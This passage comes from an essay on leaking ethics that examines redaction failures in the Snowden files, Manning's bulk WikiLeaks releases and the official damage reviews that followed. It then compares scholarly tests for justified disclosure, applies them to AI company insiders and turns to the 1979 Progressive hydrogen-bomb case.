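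People are still finding failed redactions. In May 2026 Libroot, an anonymous group that re-examines the published files, reported that it had undone almost every redaction in a presentation that Der Spiegel published in 2014. It recovered the full names of at least 14 NSA employees and the names of organisations the agency had targeted. When several newsrooms hold the same document, the least careful one can also undo the others' redactions. Libroot reconstructed one heavily redacted slide from Brazilian television footage of the same slide.

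Storing the archive was also a risk. A thief or foreign intelligence service that got into any one of the places holding copies would have had everything the editors had left out of their stories. The public record doesn't settle whether this happened. The House committee cited a Russian legislator who said that Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow, but Snowden insists that he never gave anyone the full collection.

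### Reforms and damage

In January 2014 President Barack Obama announced that the government would stop holding Americans' phone records in bulk, and he limited the purposes for which agencies could use communications collected in bulk abroad. An early assessment in the Columbia Journalism Review found that Congress had made no significant change to the law. In May 2015, however, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the law had never authorised the phone-records programme, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the programme in its existing form.

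Companies also changed their practices. Gellman recalls that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo decided to encrypt the links between their data centres after he and a colleague revealed that the NSA was breaking into them. Clapper saw this kind of change as damage. The Intercept's *Spy Chief Complains That Edward Snowden Sped Up Spread of Encryption* (2016) reports him saying that the leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years, a figure he attributed to the NSA. Better encryption protects ordinary users from criminals but also makes it harder for the NSA to monitor terrorists, so officials count as harm some of what Snowden's supporters count as success.

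Republicans and Democrats on the House committee went much further, unanimously endorsing a report concluding that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage", including the loss of sources of intelligence that had saved American lives. They expected the damage to eventually cost the government billions of dollars to repair. They also argued that he could have brought his concerns to the committee. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the oversight committees had failed to understand or represent public concern about surveillance before the leaks, which makes it doubtful that complaining to them would have achieved much.

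Outsiders can't check most of the committee's claims about damage because censors blacked out the examples when the government declassified the report in December 2016. The Intercept (2015) noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency had earlier released its own damage assessments almost entirely redacted. Some of the alleged harm was also conditional. The committee wrote that eight of 13 items identified by the Defense Department concerned military capabilities, and that American troops would face greater risk if Russia or China had the information. The intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of the collection.

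Snowden called the report "accidentally exonerating", according to Common Dreams (2016). Gellman called it dishonest and listed factual errors. The committee wrote, for example, that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen state records showing that he passed the test in 2004. Mistakes like this make the committee look careless, but they have no bearing on whether the leaks hurt intelligence work. Gellman, who was defending his own reporting, accepted that the leaks did some damage but believed they did much more good.

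Other evidence suggests that officials blamed Snowden for too much. According to a 2011 NSA document quoted by The Intercept (2015), the agency lost access to Osama bin Laden's communications in 1998, long before the leak. The Daily Beast's *Leaked Qaeda Plot Rocks U.S. Intel* (2013) summarises a New York Times report that a different leak, about intercepted messages between al-Qaeda leaders, had hurt counterterrorism more than Snowden's. It seems very likely that Snowden's leak did some damage, but the public evidence is too limited to show how much.

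### Documents unrelated to domestic surveillance

The committee also objected that the "vast majority" of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy. Clapper made a milder version of this criticism in 2015, granting that the leaks had forced some needed transparency about surveillance at home but saying that Snowden had also exposed many other things.

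How far this is true depends partly on whose privacy counts. The Bahamas programme recorded the calls of an entire friendly country that nearly five million Americans visit each year, though it was not domestic surveillance. The encryption stories were mostly about foreign intelligence methods, but they concerned nearly everyone who uses the internet. Few people would apply this defence to documents about military capabilities, which Snowden did not need in order to show that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records.

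The journalists published very little of Snowden's collection, which is a good answer to the charge of reckless publication. But copying files creates risks even if nobody publishes them. The Defense Department could not tell who had which files, so it reviewed all 1.5 million as though they might be compromised. The government had treated the whole Pentagon study the same way in 1971, when it could not verify what Ellsberg had held back.

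It is also uncertain whether the military documents ever reached the journalists. Snowden may have left them out if he evaluated everything he handed over. If he did not evaluate everything, he was relying on reporters to recognise dangers he had not looked for himself, and they sometimes missed them. In 2015, for example, The Intercept published a large set of NSA presentations on one of the agency's search systems. Ten years later, Libroot examined the screenshots in one presentation and found evidence that the NSA had broken into the network of Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer.

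## What did Chelsea Manning's bulk releases reveal, and what harm did they do?

Journalists published only a small part of what Snowden gave them. Far more of Chelsea Manning's files had reached the public three years earlier, mostly through bulk release, which means publishing a whole collection of records without deciding on each one. In early 2010 Manning, a 22-year-old US Army intelligence analyst serving in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 files about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the prison at Guantanamo Bay and American diplomacy. Researchers found thousands of unreported deaths in the files, which also named people who had talked to American soldiers.

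### What Manning chose to send

*US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) is a transcript of the statement in which Manning explained her choices to a court-martial. The two largest military collections she released were reports of "significant activities", the short entries that army units write about events such as bomb attacks and firefights. Manning regarded them as historical data. She said that press officers or journalists had already made most of the events public, and that the reports normally lost their sensitivity within 48 to 72 hours. The same databases held more than a hundred types of report, including intelligence from human sources. Manning had copied many of the human-source reports for her work, but she did not send them to WikiLeaks.

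Manning selected files by category rather than by document. She judged the Guantanamo files unimportant to national security because they were several years old, named no sources and discussed some detainees who had already left. For the diplomatic cables, she looked up the State Department's marking rules and found that the label on these cables allowed wide distribution. Thousands of officials and soldiers could already read them. Even so, she said the cables were the only files she was not "absolutely certain" couldn't harm the United States, and she expected them to cause embarrassment.

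She had read virtually every cable about Iraq and many others that interested her, but she can't have read all 251,287. She also told the court that the vast majority were unclassified, but the actual figure was 133,887, or 53 per cent.

Manning picked a few items individually, including a video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad, two of them Reuters employees. Reuters had asked the military for the video without success. That one file was enough to prove what had happened in the incident. She sent the war reports because she wanted people to analyse them over a long period and rethink how the US was fighting.

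Manning tried to reach news outlets before she turned to WikiLeaks. On leave in January 2010, she telephoned The Washington Post and spoke for about five minutes to a woman who said she was a reporter. The woman said senior editors would have to see the material before deciding, and Manning felt the woman hadn't taken her seriously. At The New York Times she reached an answering machine, and nobody called back. A blizzard kept her from visiting Politico. On 3 February she uploaded the war reports to WikiLeaks with a note she had originally drafted for the Post. The note suggested waiting perhaps 90 to 100 days to work out how to release so much data. It also said the data had "already been sanitized of any source identifying information", which was wrong. The formal informant reports were in another part of the database, but the war reports included names that soldiers had written down of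 people they met on patrol.

### How WikiLeaks filtered the files

WikiLeaks had more than 91,000 Afghan reports and published about 76,000 of them in July 2010, alongside stories in The New York Times, The Guardian and Der Spiegel. John Goetz, who worked on the files for Der Spiegel, later gave evidence in the British extradition case against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. According to the court's summary of his evidence in *USA v Assange* (2021), a New York Times reporter passed on a White House request to remove informants' names. Assange replied that he would withhold 15,000 reports, and would consider removing other names if the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave technical help. Goetz believed that WikiLeaks never published the 15,000. Withholding them did not protect people named in the reports that WikiLeaks had published.

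WikiLeaks used software to redact the Iraq reports, which followed on 22 October. There were about 390,000 reports, too many to edit by hand, and none of the newspapers could suggest a method. Hamit Dardagan of Iraq Body Count, a group that records civilian deaths, wrote a program that deleted every word not found in an English dictionary. This removed most Arabic names without anyone having to list them. His colleague John Sloboda testified that WikiLeaks resisted pressure from its media partners to hurry. Scoop's *Assange’s Eighth Day At The Old Bailey* describes weeks of testing, debugging and rerunning the program.

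Goetz said that WikiLeaks removed more than the Defense Department had when it released some of the same material under the Freedom of Information Act. But people checked only a sample of the filter's output, and a lawyer for the US government told the court that informants' names had still got through. Sloboda said he had not known this. A dictionary filter misses any name that is also an English word, and it leaves in details such as the date and place of a meeting, which neighbours might recognise. It also deletes the names of the dead, which Iraq Body Count wanted the public to have. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* explains that the group nevertheless accepted heavy redaction as the best option short of postponing the release indefinitely.

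WikiLeaks took the most care with the diplomatic cables. From November 2010 it published them in small batches, relying on journalists in each country to say which names needed protection. State Department officials also told Der Spiegel which cables worried them, and Goetz said that WikiLeaks made the redactions the officials wanted. By the beginning of August 2011 only about 20,000 cables were public, according to WikiLeaks (2011), and at that rate the rest would have taken nearly eight years. Later that month WikiLeaks released the 133,887 unclassified cables within about a week.

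### How the unredacted cables escaped

By then, anyone who knew where to look could already get the complete, unredacted set. In the summer of 2010, Assange had agreed to give the Guardian journalist David Leigh access to all the cables. He put them in an encrypted file on a WikiLeaks server and told Leigh the passphrase, which was too long for a computer to guess in a reasonable time. Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist who reconstructed the events for the court, considered this a routine way to share private data.

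In December 2010, attacks on the WikiLeaks website made it hard to reach, and WikiLeaks asked supporters to host copies of the site. Some copies included the encrypted file, probably by accident. In February 2011, Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks that included the passphrase. The Guardian thought the key no longer had any value, according to Schneier's *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, but nobody can change the passphrase on a copy that someone else already holds.

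For about six months hardly anyone connected the two. WikiLeaks could not recall the copies, and warning people about them would have told them what to look for (in Bostrom's terms, an attention hazard). The secret came out through a quarrel between Assange and his former spokesman, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, who had taken files with him when he left. In *Leak at WikiLeaks*, Stöcker blames carelessness, coincidence, indiscretion and confusion on several sides.

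On 25 August 2011 the German weekly Der Freitag reported that the file and the passphrase were both on the internet, without saying where. Assange had telephoned its editor before publication because he feared for informants, and over the following days he tried urgently to alert the State Department. On 31 August a blogger, Nigel Parry, found the file and tweeted its location. Within an hour someone had uploaded the decrypted cables, and Cryptome soon posted them too. The next morning the US government used the passphrase from Leigh's book to get its own copy. WikiLeaks published the full set on 2 September, and several newspapers condemned it for doing so. Foreign intelligence services could already get the cables, but WikiLeaks made them much easier for everyone else to find.

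Nobody had broken the encryption or undone a redaction. The names in the cables could endanger people for decades, so the passphrase had to stay secret that long, even though the people who knew it had fallen out or thought it no longer mattered. Ellsberg had avoided this problem by making only one copy of his most sensitive volumes. Manning, who was in military custody by the time the newspapers began publishing the cables, could do nothing to protect the passphrase.

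### What the damage reviews found

Soon after the Afghan release, Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, suggested that Assange might be to blame for the deaths of soldiers or Afghan civilians. HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names* contrasts this with the testimony of Brigadier General Robert Carr, who led the Pentagon's task force on the leak. At Manning's sentencing hearing in July 2013, Carr said the task force had found about 900 Afghans identified in some way in the reports. He knew of nobody in Afghanistan or Iraq whom insurgents had killed as a result. The Taliban had claimed one such killing, but the dead man's name was not in the files.

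Not all 900 people named were necessarily in danger. Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* reports Carr's evidence that some had died before the release and others had been insurgents. Soldiers had spelled the names in English letters, which made people harder to trace. Scoop's *Outcomes Of Wikileaks Investigation* summarises an Australian defence review, which concluded that the Afghan documents did not clearly identify any local sources.

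Even so, American commanders considered the risk serious enough to spend months warning people. Rear Admiral Kevin Donegan, who issued the orders, testified that the work began in 2010 and that he didn't get the final report until May 2011. In some places troops had to notify whole villages. Donegan said that insurgents could identify people from the place and time of an event as well as by name, and that people could be at risk without being formal informants. The number of people involved was classified, according to Courthouse News' *U.S. Had to Help Afghans Manning Left Vulnerable, Witness Testifies*.

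Prosecutors wanted a sentence of up to 136 years, so they had a strong incentive to identify a victim. After three years they had not named one in open court, which is good evidence that the leak did not cause many deaths that officials could trace. It is weaker evidence about deaths they couldn't trace, because armed groups in rural Afghanistan did not have to explain whom they killed or why. The warnings may also have saved some people. The names were still available after the trial, so the Taliban could look them up after retaking power in 2021.

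Carr also said that sources "quit talking to us" and that the Guantanamo files had stalled negotiations over transferring prisoners to other countries, according to *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Fuller's *Reaction to WikiLeaks* (2013), written for Manning's support network, recounts that the defence got him to agree that military tactics change often, so reports of past events did not necessarily reveal current tactics.

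Military analysts had been more pessimistic about the exposure of tactics. The Joint IED Defeat Organization, which studied ways to counter homemade bombs, reviewed 3,970 of the leaked Afghan reports in September 2010 and judged that about 20 per cent gave away something useful to insurgents. In January 2011 it estimated that about 40 per cent of 111,000 Iraq reports did so, after reading a sample of 1,890 and having a computer sort the rest. Many of these compromises were minor, such as procedures that anyone watching a patrol could see. The analysts were predicting how insurgents would respond rather than measuring how they had. They may also have worked from the military's own copies of the Iraq reports, in which case they would have counted details that WikiLeaks had removed.

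The task force's June 2011 report stayed secret until 2017, when BuzzFeed News obtained a copy with more than half of it redacted. BuzzFeed News summarised it as finding no real harm to US interests. The task force did conclude that the Afghan reports would have no "significant impact" on American operations, and that the Iraq data would not personally affect American leaders there. But it also warned of possible "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population. Sampathkumar (2017), in *Chelsea Manning's leaks did not damage US national security, says government report*, objected that many news outlets had wrongly reported these findings as "no harm". The task force expected the leak to do the most harm to Afghans, Iraqis and other foreigners who had cooperated with the US.

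The public knows least about harm from the cables. At Manning's sentencing, the court heard all testimony about specific cables in closed session. Goetz knew of nobody their publication had harmed. In 2024 the US government was still seeking Assange's extradition on the ground that he had put many innocent people at "grave and imminent risk", according to the High Court's judgment in *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024).

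### What only complete records could show

The Iraq reports are the best example of evidence that a small selection could not have provided. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimates that the reports contained about 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody had reported publicly, with a likely range of 13,500 to 16,800. The group's researchers read all 360 reports that recorded 20 or more deaths in the categories they studied, plus a random sample of 500 reports with fewer deaths, and checked whether each death was already in their own database.

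More than 95 per cent of the civilian deaths in incidents that killed ten or more people were already known, mainly from the press, compared with about 73 per cent in incidents that killed one or two. The unreported deaths were mostly from shootings, executions and checkpoint killings that were each too small to make the news. Nobody selecting the most striking documents would have chosen the reports of these deaths, and no single page mattered very much, as Ellsberg had argued about the Pentagon study.

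Official totals could not have revealed these deaths either. The Defense Department had published casualty figures, but they were lower than Iraq Body Count's, so they seemed to add nothing. The researchers needed the date, place and victims of each incident to discover that the military had recorded thousands of deaths missing from Iraq Body Count's larger total. In a companion article, Iraq Body Count gives the example of 35 bodies found in Baghdad on 1 November 2006. Its database had a single entry for them, while the military had filed 27 separate reports with times, neighbourhoods and some of the victims' names. Families still searching for someone who disappeared that day could use these details.

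A complete collection can also show what the record-keepers left out. Iraq Body Count had evidence of at least 1,226 civilian deaths in the two American assaults on Fallujah in 2004. The military's reports included almost none of them, but did record nearly 800 "enemy" deaths. If Manning had chosen the reports one by one, readers might have suspected her of leaving out those deaths. Because she copied the whole table, the gap is evidence of how the military kept its records, though it doesn't show whether soldiers omitted the deaths deliberately or classified dead civilians as enemies.

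The figure of 15,000 remains an estimate. By December 2020 the group had added about 5,400 deaths found only in the leaked reports, and was still working through the rest with limited money. Dougherty (2020) writes in *Punishing the publisher*, an article defending Assange, that the reports supplied nearly half of the incidents in the database in which troops killed civilians at checkpoints or near patrols. The US government has not published the equivalent records for 2010 and 2011.

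### The case for bulk release

Defenders of bulk release can argue that a source doesn't know enough to choose what to release. Manning could not have known which reports would fill gaps in a database in London, or which cables would help a court case. Goetz had been investigating the CIA's kidnapping of Khalid el-Masri, but he didn't learn how hard American diplomats had pressed Germany not to pursue the agents responsible until he read the cables. Clive Stafford Smith, a lawyer for Guantanamo prisoners, used the leaked assessments to understand the allegations against his clients.

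Newspapers also choose what to publish with their own readers in mind. WikiLeaks complained in August 2011 that its Western partners had neglected much of the world and were losing interest. When it published the unclassified cables, people began finding stories about corruption and risky construction projects in their own countries. A small group of editors, however careful, would probably have missed many of these. Readers who can see the whole record also do not have to trust an editor or a source to represent it fairly.

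This is a strong argument for letting many people examine complete records, but a weaker one for publishing everything to everyone. Iraq Body Count made its estimate of 15,000 deaths before the public release. Its researchers worked from the full reports on a secure server, and Sloboda had signed a non-disclosure agreement. This was a form of managed access, in which only approved people see sensitive material, under agreed conditions. The count did not require publishing informants' names. Publication let others check the work to some extent, even though the reports were heavily redacted.

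Managed access would have worked less well for the cables, because nobody could list in advance everyone who might find something important in them. But the cables named informants in countries such as Iran and China, and spotting those names took local knowledge, so a dictionary program could not do it. The case for bulk release is therefore strongest for records like the Iraq reports, which followed a standard format, described past events and were still useful after software had removed the names.

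## How much may a justified disclosure contain?

Ellsberg withheld four of the 47 volumes of the Pentagon Papers from the press, Snowden let reporters make most of the decisions about what to publish, and Manning leaked whole databases. Several philosophers and lawyers have proposed tests for when such disclosures are acceptable. They broadly agree that a leak can be justified if it exposes serious wrongdoing and the leaker limits the harm. They disagree about whether a leaker may include documents that do not help to prove the wrongdoing, and about who has to show that a disclosure was harmful.

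### Five proposals

The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets one of the strictest tests for a justified disclosure in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*, he thinks a disclosure must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and "not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety". The leaker must also use the least drastic means of drawing attention to the abuse, and must give their name so that the public can examine their motives. The abstract of his chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* adds that the wrongdoing must pose an immediate and serious threat to the public interest. In *Live and Let Leak* (2014), a review of the book, the journalist Jack Shafer counts five conditions, including that the disclosure be limited in scale. Shafer found Sagar's recommendations too impractical and restrictive,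 partly because he thought Sagar overestimated the damage leaks cause.

The philosopher Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, also sets conditions, but treats them as considerations that normally apply rather than strict requirements. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should try lawful channels first, unless they would be useless, and take serious precautions to minimise harm. These include editing the information, for example to remove the names of innocent people it puts at risk, and choosing its recipients carefully to keep it away from foreign spies.

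Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), says less about quantity. He thinks the aim of informing citizens can justify a leak if there are good reasons to believe the operation it exposes doesn't legitimately need secrecy, and if the disclosure has no bad consequences for American personnel in the field. He expects these two conditions to rule out many leaks. He also holds leakers responsible for where their documents go. In his view, they should give secrets only to people whose later behaviour they can be reasonably confident about, and should do their best to ensure that the documents serve only the leakers' own purpose.

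*A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014) proposes a criminal defence for leakers. A defendant would have to show that the disclosure could reasonably be seen as exposing a substantial violation of law or a systemic failure, that they took reasonable steps to limit the harm, and that they used a channel likely to reach the public. They could limit the harm by releasing only material about the wrongdoing, by redacting documents so that they reveal only the minimum necessary, by waiting until the danger had passed, or by going to an organisation able to handle sensitive files responsibly. Benkler expects leakers of large collections to rely mainly on such organisations.

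The government would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the benefits the leaker could reasonably expect. Benkler puts this burden on the government because officials know more about the harm and have often exaggerated it. He would also exclude harm that comes from the wrongdoing itself, such as the anger caused by photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Otherwise, exposing a worse crime would be harder to defend. General harm, such as diplomats writing less frankly, would carry little weight, but naming people who would be endangered as a result would count.

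In *Leaks and the Limits of Press Freedom*, Eric Boot (2019) asks whether publishing information would serve the public interest better than keeping it secret. He defines the public interest as the conditions everyone needs to form and pursue their own plans in life, such as the rule of law, basic rights, political accountability and national security. When these conflict, he weighs the harm to one against the benefit to another. He applies this test to journalists, who in his view can be wrong to publish even a genuine document if, for example, the harm to national security outweighs the benefit to political accountability.

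Boot also rejects the idea that more information is always better. He contrasts two leaks. Journalists from more than a hundred media organisations worked together to analyse the 11.5 million leaked documents in the Panama Papers, whereas WikiLeaks put stolen Democratic Party e-mails online in full in 2016. He thinks a mass of unsorted documents can confuse readers, so a leaker who releases everything may defeat their own purpose even if nobody gets hurt.

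These accounts combine two rules that can conflict. Under a necessity rule, leakers may disclose only what the public needs in order to see the wrongdoing. Under a proportion rule, the benefits must outweigh the harm. Suppose someone leaks ten memos that prove a crime and a thousand harmless, irrelevant ones. Leaking the irrelevant memos breaks the necessity rule but not the proportion rule. Sagar's limit on scale would count against it, whereas neither Delmas nor Walzer states a rule against harmless extra material. Benkler falls in between. He wants leakers to release only what is necessary "where feasible", but would forgive weak efforts to limit harm if the wrongdoing was serious enough.

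### Legal versions

Benkler's defence is not part of US law. *The Public Interest Defense*, an article from Northwestern University's law school, says genuine reform is unlikely because the government has little interest in giving power to dissenters. It also describes law professor Heidi Kitrosser's proposal that judges weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harms instead of deferring to officials' claims about those harms.

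European law leaves more room for this kind of balancing. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, including those that protect national security or confidential information. Boot cites the European Court of Human Rights' 2008 decision in *Guja v. Moldova* to support the view that serving the public interest can justify a breach of secrecy. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the court made journalists' protection depend on good faith, an accurate factual basis, and "reliable and precise" information. The last requirement affects redaction, because an editor who paraphrases a dangerous passage too loosely may give readers a false account of it.

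Benkler's defence includes a list of subjects on which courts should presume that disclosure was reasonable, such as human-rights violations, official deception about going to war, secret laws and surveillance programmes. He bases this list on the Tshwane Principles on national security and the public's right to information, which non-governmental organisations developed in 2013. Most of the list concerns what a leak is about rather than how much it contains. But it also includes disclosures that focus narrowly on evidence of particular legal violations, which gives leakers a reason to be selective.

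### Comparing Ellsberg, Snowden and Manning

Four requirements recur in these proposals, though not every author includes all of them.

| Requirement | Ellsberg | Snowden | Manning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the public needed this material to see the wrongdoing | Mostly met: the pattern of deception ran through thousands of pages | Contested: met for phone records, doubtful for spying on individual targets and for military files | Contested: met for the helicopter video and the Iraq reports, doubtful for most cables |
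| Proportion: the benefit outweighed the harm | Met, judging by later evidence | Contested: the leaks led to reforms, but outsiders cannot check most claims of damage | Contested: the files revealed thousands of deaths but identified about 900 Afghans |
| Care in selection | Met: he withheld four volumes and had message numbers removed | Contested: he left most decisions to editors, who made some mistakes | Mostly not met: she left out informant reports but missed names in other files |
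| Choice of recipient | Mostly met: a Senate committee and established newspapers, but with no enforceable conditions | Mostly met: Walzer objects to one newspaper | Contested: Benkler and Delmas defend the choice of WikiLeaks, and Walzer rejects it |

Ellsberg's case is the least controversial. Benkler calls it the paradigm of defensible whistleblowing, and Walzer thinks most Americans have probably come to believe that Ellsberg did the right thing.

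Whether Snowden disclosed too much depends on which files one considers. Benkler divides the published material into four groups: the weakening of encryption, the bulk collection of communications, the secret court that oversaw surveillance, and Tailored Access Operations, in which the NSA broke into specific computers. He thinks the defence should cover the first three but not the fourth on its own. Tailored Access Operations resembled an ordinary search of a suspect, so exposing them was the least likely to reveal abuse and the most likely to damage operations. Benkler would still let Snowden use the defence, because most of what Snowden disclosed was important enough. A strict necessity rule would not excuse the unnecessary disclosures, even if the rest were justified.

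Benkler finds that the benefits of Snowden's disclosures outweighed the harm because he gives little weight to a gradual loss of surveillance capability. But he was writing before Clapper said in 2015 that Afghanistan had shut down an important source of warnings for Americans serving there. That loss was specific and immediate, so it would be harder to dismiss under Benkler's test, although WikiLeaks probably caused it, rather than the journalists Snowden chose.

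Delmas calls the way Snowden's documents were released "quite exemplary", largely because experienced editors checked them. This seems too generous given the failed redactions, although using editors was a real precaution. The harder question is whether Snowden gave the editors military files that he should have removed first, and the answer is not publicly known.

Walzer objects that Snowden also gave information to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. He says Snowden had no reason to believe that it was committed to democratic decision-making in the United States. This objection is fair if the only purpose was to inform American voters. It is weaker if people abroad also had a right to know that the NSA was spying on them, and Benkler argues that human rights protect innocent foreigners from surveillance too.

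Benkler thinks the defence would have applied to Manning if she had released only the files showing the most serious wrongs. Because most of the documents she sent did not show grave violations, he would have used the defence only to reduce her 35-year sentence, which he considered far too long. He also says the cables revealed possible violations by other governments but not by the US. This overlooks what the journalist John Goetz learned from them about American pressure on Germany in the el-Masri kidnapping case, although someone could have disclosed those cables without the other quarter of a million.

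Whether a disclosure is proportionate depends partly on whose safety counts. Manning's leak mainly endangered foreigners who had cooperated with the US, but Walzer's condition mentions only American personnel, so as worded it would not count danger to an Afghan village elder. Delmas's concern for identifiable, innocent people is a better standard. She concludes that Manning's failure to minimise harm may "stain" the justification for the leak without necessarily destroying it, because the public learned so much. WikiLeaks at first withheld or redacted many of the documents, contrary to her accusation that it dumped them online unedited, but it did not do so well enough to protect everyone.

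Walzer considers WikiLeaks the wrong kind of intermediary because its directors have partisan and personal aims. But he relies on what the public has learned in recent years, whereas Manning had to choose in early 2010. Delmas points out that WikiLeaks had by then published a manual from the Guantanamo prison camp, which made it a reasonable choice for someone concerned about human rights. Benkler testified at Manning's court-martial that a reasonable leaker at the time could have expected WikiLeaks to limit the harm. Manning had also tried two major newspapers first. The later leak of the unredacted cables doesn't show that she chose carelessly, especially since a Guardian journalist had published the passphrase.

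### Is the necessity rule too strict?

One objection to the necessity rule is that leakers often can't tell what the public needs until other people have read the material. If Manning had released only the files that showed the worst wrongs, as Benkler would have preferred, she would have left out most of the unreported deaths that Iraq Body Count later found in the military's reports.

But leakers who don't know what is useful probably don't know what is dangerous either. Manning wrongly assured WikiLeaks that the war reports no longer identified any sources. According to Shafer, Sagar would keep leaking illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Walzer notes that officials have analysts and advisers to help them foresee consequences, whereas a whistleblower usually has to decide alone.

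The leaker can avoid some of this difficulty by giving a large collection to a careful recipient, who then publishes only what is necessary. The Panama Papers journalists worked this way, and in effect so did the reporters who found the encryption programme in Snowden's archive. The recipient can find unexpected evidence without making every document public. This fails if the recipient is careless or someone steals the files, so the leaker still needs a reason to hand over especially dangerous material, even to people they trust.

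The other objection is that officials can easily deny or dismiss a narrow disclosure. If Ellsberg had released a single memo, officials could have said it reflected a bad week or a minority opinion. Benkler describes how members of Congress who had concerns about the NSA's bulk collection could not explain them publicly, and suggests this secrecy as one possible reason Congress did nothing to limit the programmes for years.

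How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. The first story from Snowden's files was about a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over call records every day. That order was enough to show that the practice existed, and a thousand more documents would have added little. Showing that officials misled the public for twenty years takes a much longer record. The necessity rule allows this if it limits a disclosure to what the claim requires rather than to a set number of pages.

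A narrow disclosure can also lead to an investigation by people with the power to demand more information. After Snowden's leak, the heads of the NSA and the intelligence community said that collecting phone records had helped to foil 54 terrorist plots. Benkler recounts that a Senate inquiry found at most one case where the programme had been decisive, which concerned an $8,500 transfer to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The senators established this by questioning officials, so nobody had to leak the details of 54 investigations. But such an inquiry requires a legislature or court willing to act, and Ellsberg had searched for one for more than a year without success.

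If no institution investigates, a leaker could release a little at first and more if officials lie about it. Walzer accepts that a false official claim of harm would justify further whistleblowing. But he also wants whistleblowers to identify themselves, and acknowledges that they will then lose access to secrets. Any further evidence would have to come from another insider or from a recipient who already holds it. Leakers who release very little therefore risk being dismissed, while those who give a fuller record to a trusted recipient risk it spreading further. Which risk is worse depends on how dangerous the withheld material is.

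### Applying the tests to AI companies

These arguments mainly concern government secrets. Delmas argues that leaking is normally wrong in a democracy because citizens have collectively decided who controls state power, including the power to keep secrets. An AI company can't claim this kind of authority for its confidentiality rules. It can point to the agreements its employees signed, but Delmas thinks a promise's moral force depends partly on its content, and a promise to hide serious wrongdoing has little. The democratic argument for silence is therefore weaker for AI insiders than it was for Ellsberg, Snowden or Manning.

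The argument from harm can be much stronger for technical AI secrets than for the three leaks, which mostly endangered particular people, sources and operations. An army can try to warn the informants whom a leak has named, and an intelligence agency can replace a method that its targets have discovered. Some of Snowden's encryption files were different, since criminals could also have exploited a weakness that the NSA had put into a product. Outsiders can often misuse technical AI secrets in a similar way. Anyone who learns an elicitation method can use it on any model where it still works, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

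This makes it harder to limit the harm by waiting. A report of a military patrol usually becomes less sensitive within days, but a method for getting dangerous help from a model works until developers have fixed every version that responds to it, and they can't fix copies of the weights that other people already hold. Benkler's test also has a gap here, because it gives little weight to harm that officials cannot describe as specific and imminent. That is a sensible response to vague claims about national security, but nobody can say in advance who will misuse a reusable technique, when, or against whom, and the eventual harm could still be greater than anything that resulted from the three leaks.

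## Does the public need the technical details of a danger?

Ellsberg, Snowden and Manning mostly wanted to expose what officials had done, so an editor could usually cut the dangerous details and keep the evidence. This is harder when the evidence is technical. A magazine in 1979, two influenza laboratories in 2011 and a group of biologists in 2024 each had to decide how much to print about something that could kill a great many people. Ordinary readers didn't need a working method to debate the danger in any of these cases. Other scientists had a stronger case for seeing the details, particularly in the influenza dispute.

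### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 The Progressive, a left-wing American monthly, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, had taken a few undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. Over six months he read encyclopaedias, toured weapons plants with the government's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them what he was working on. He pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had kept secret since 1951.

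Morland's target in *The H-Bomb Secret*, the article that resulted, was secrecy itself. He told readers that he did not want to help anyone build a bomb. Nor was he publishing the details mainly to help people understand nuclear policy, "though they may well be essential" for that. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls wanting to show that nuclear bomb secrets were a hoax. If an outsider with little training could find the secret, secrecy was not protecting anyone, and the most direct way to prove that he had found it was to print it.

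In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, even data a private citizen worked out alone. They offered to help rewrite those passages so the magazine could publish the rest, but the editors refused and the government sued.

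In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" of hydrogen bomb construction to debate the issue. He thought the editors could attack government secrecy just as well without the disputed passages, and that printing them would set back non-proliferation, which the editors supported.

Warren worried that the article might spare a medium-sized country some dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. The defence argued that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal, and gave the example of the German V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. He also reasoned that a mistaken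 ban could be corrected later, unlike a mistake that led to nuclear war. On 26 March he granted an injunction against the disputed passages, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

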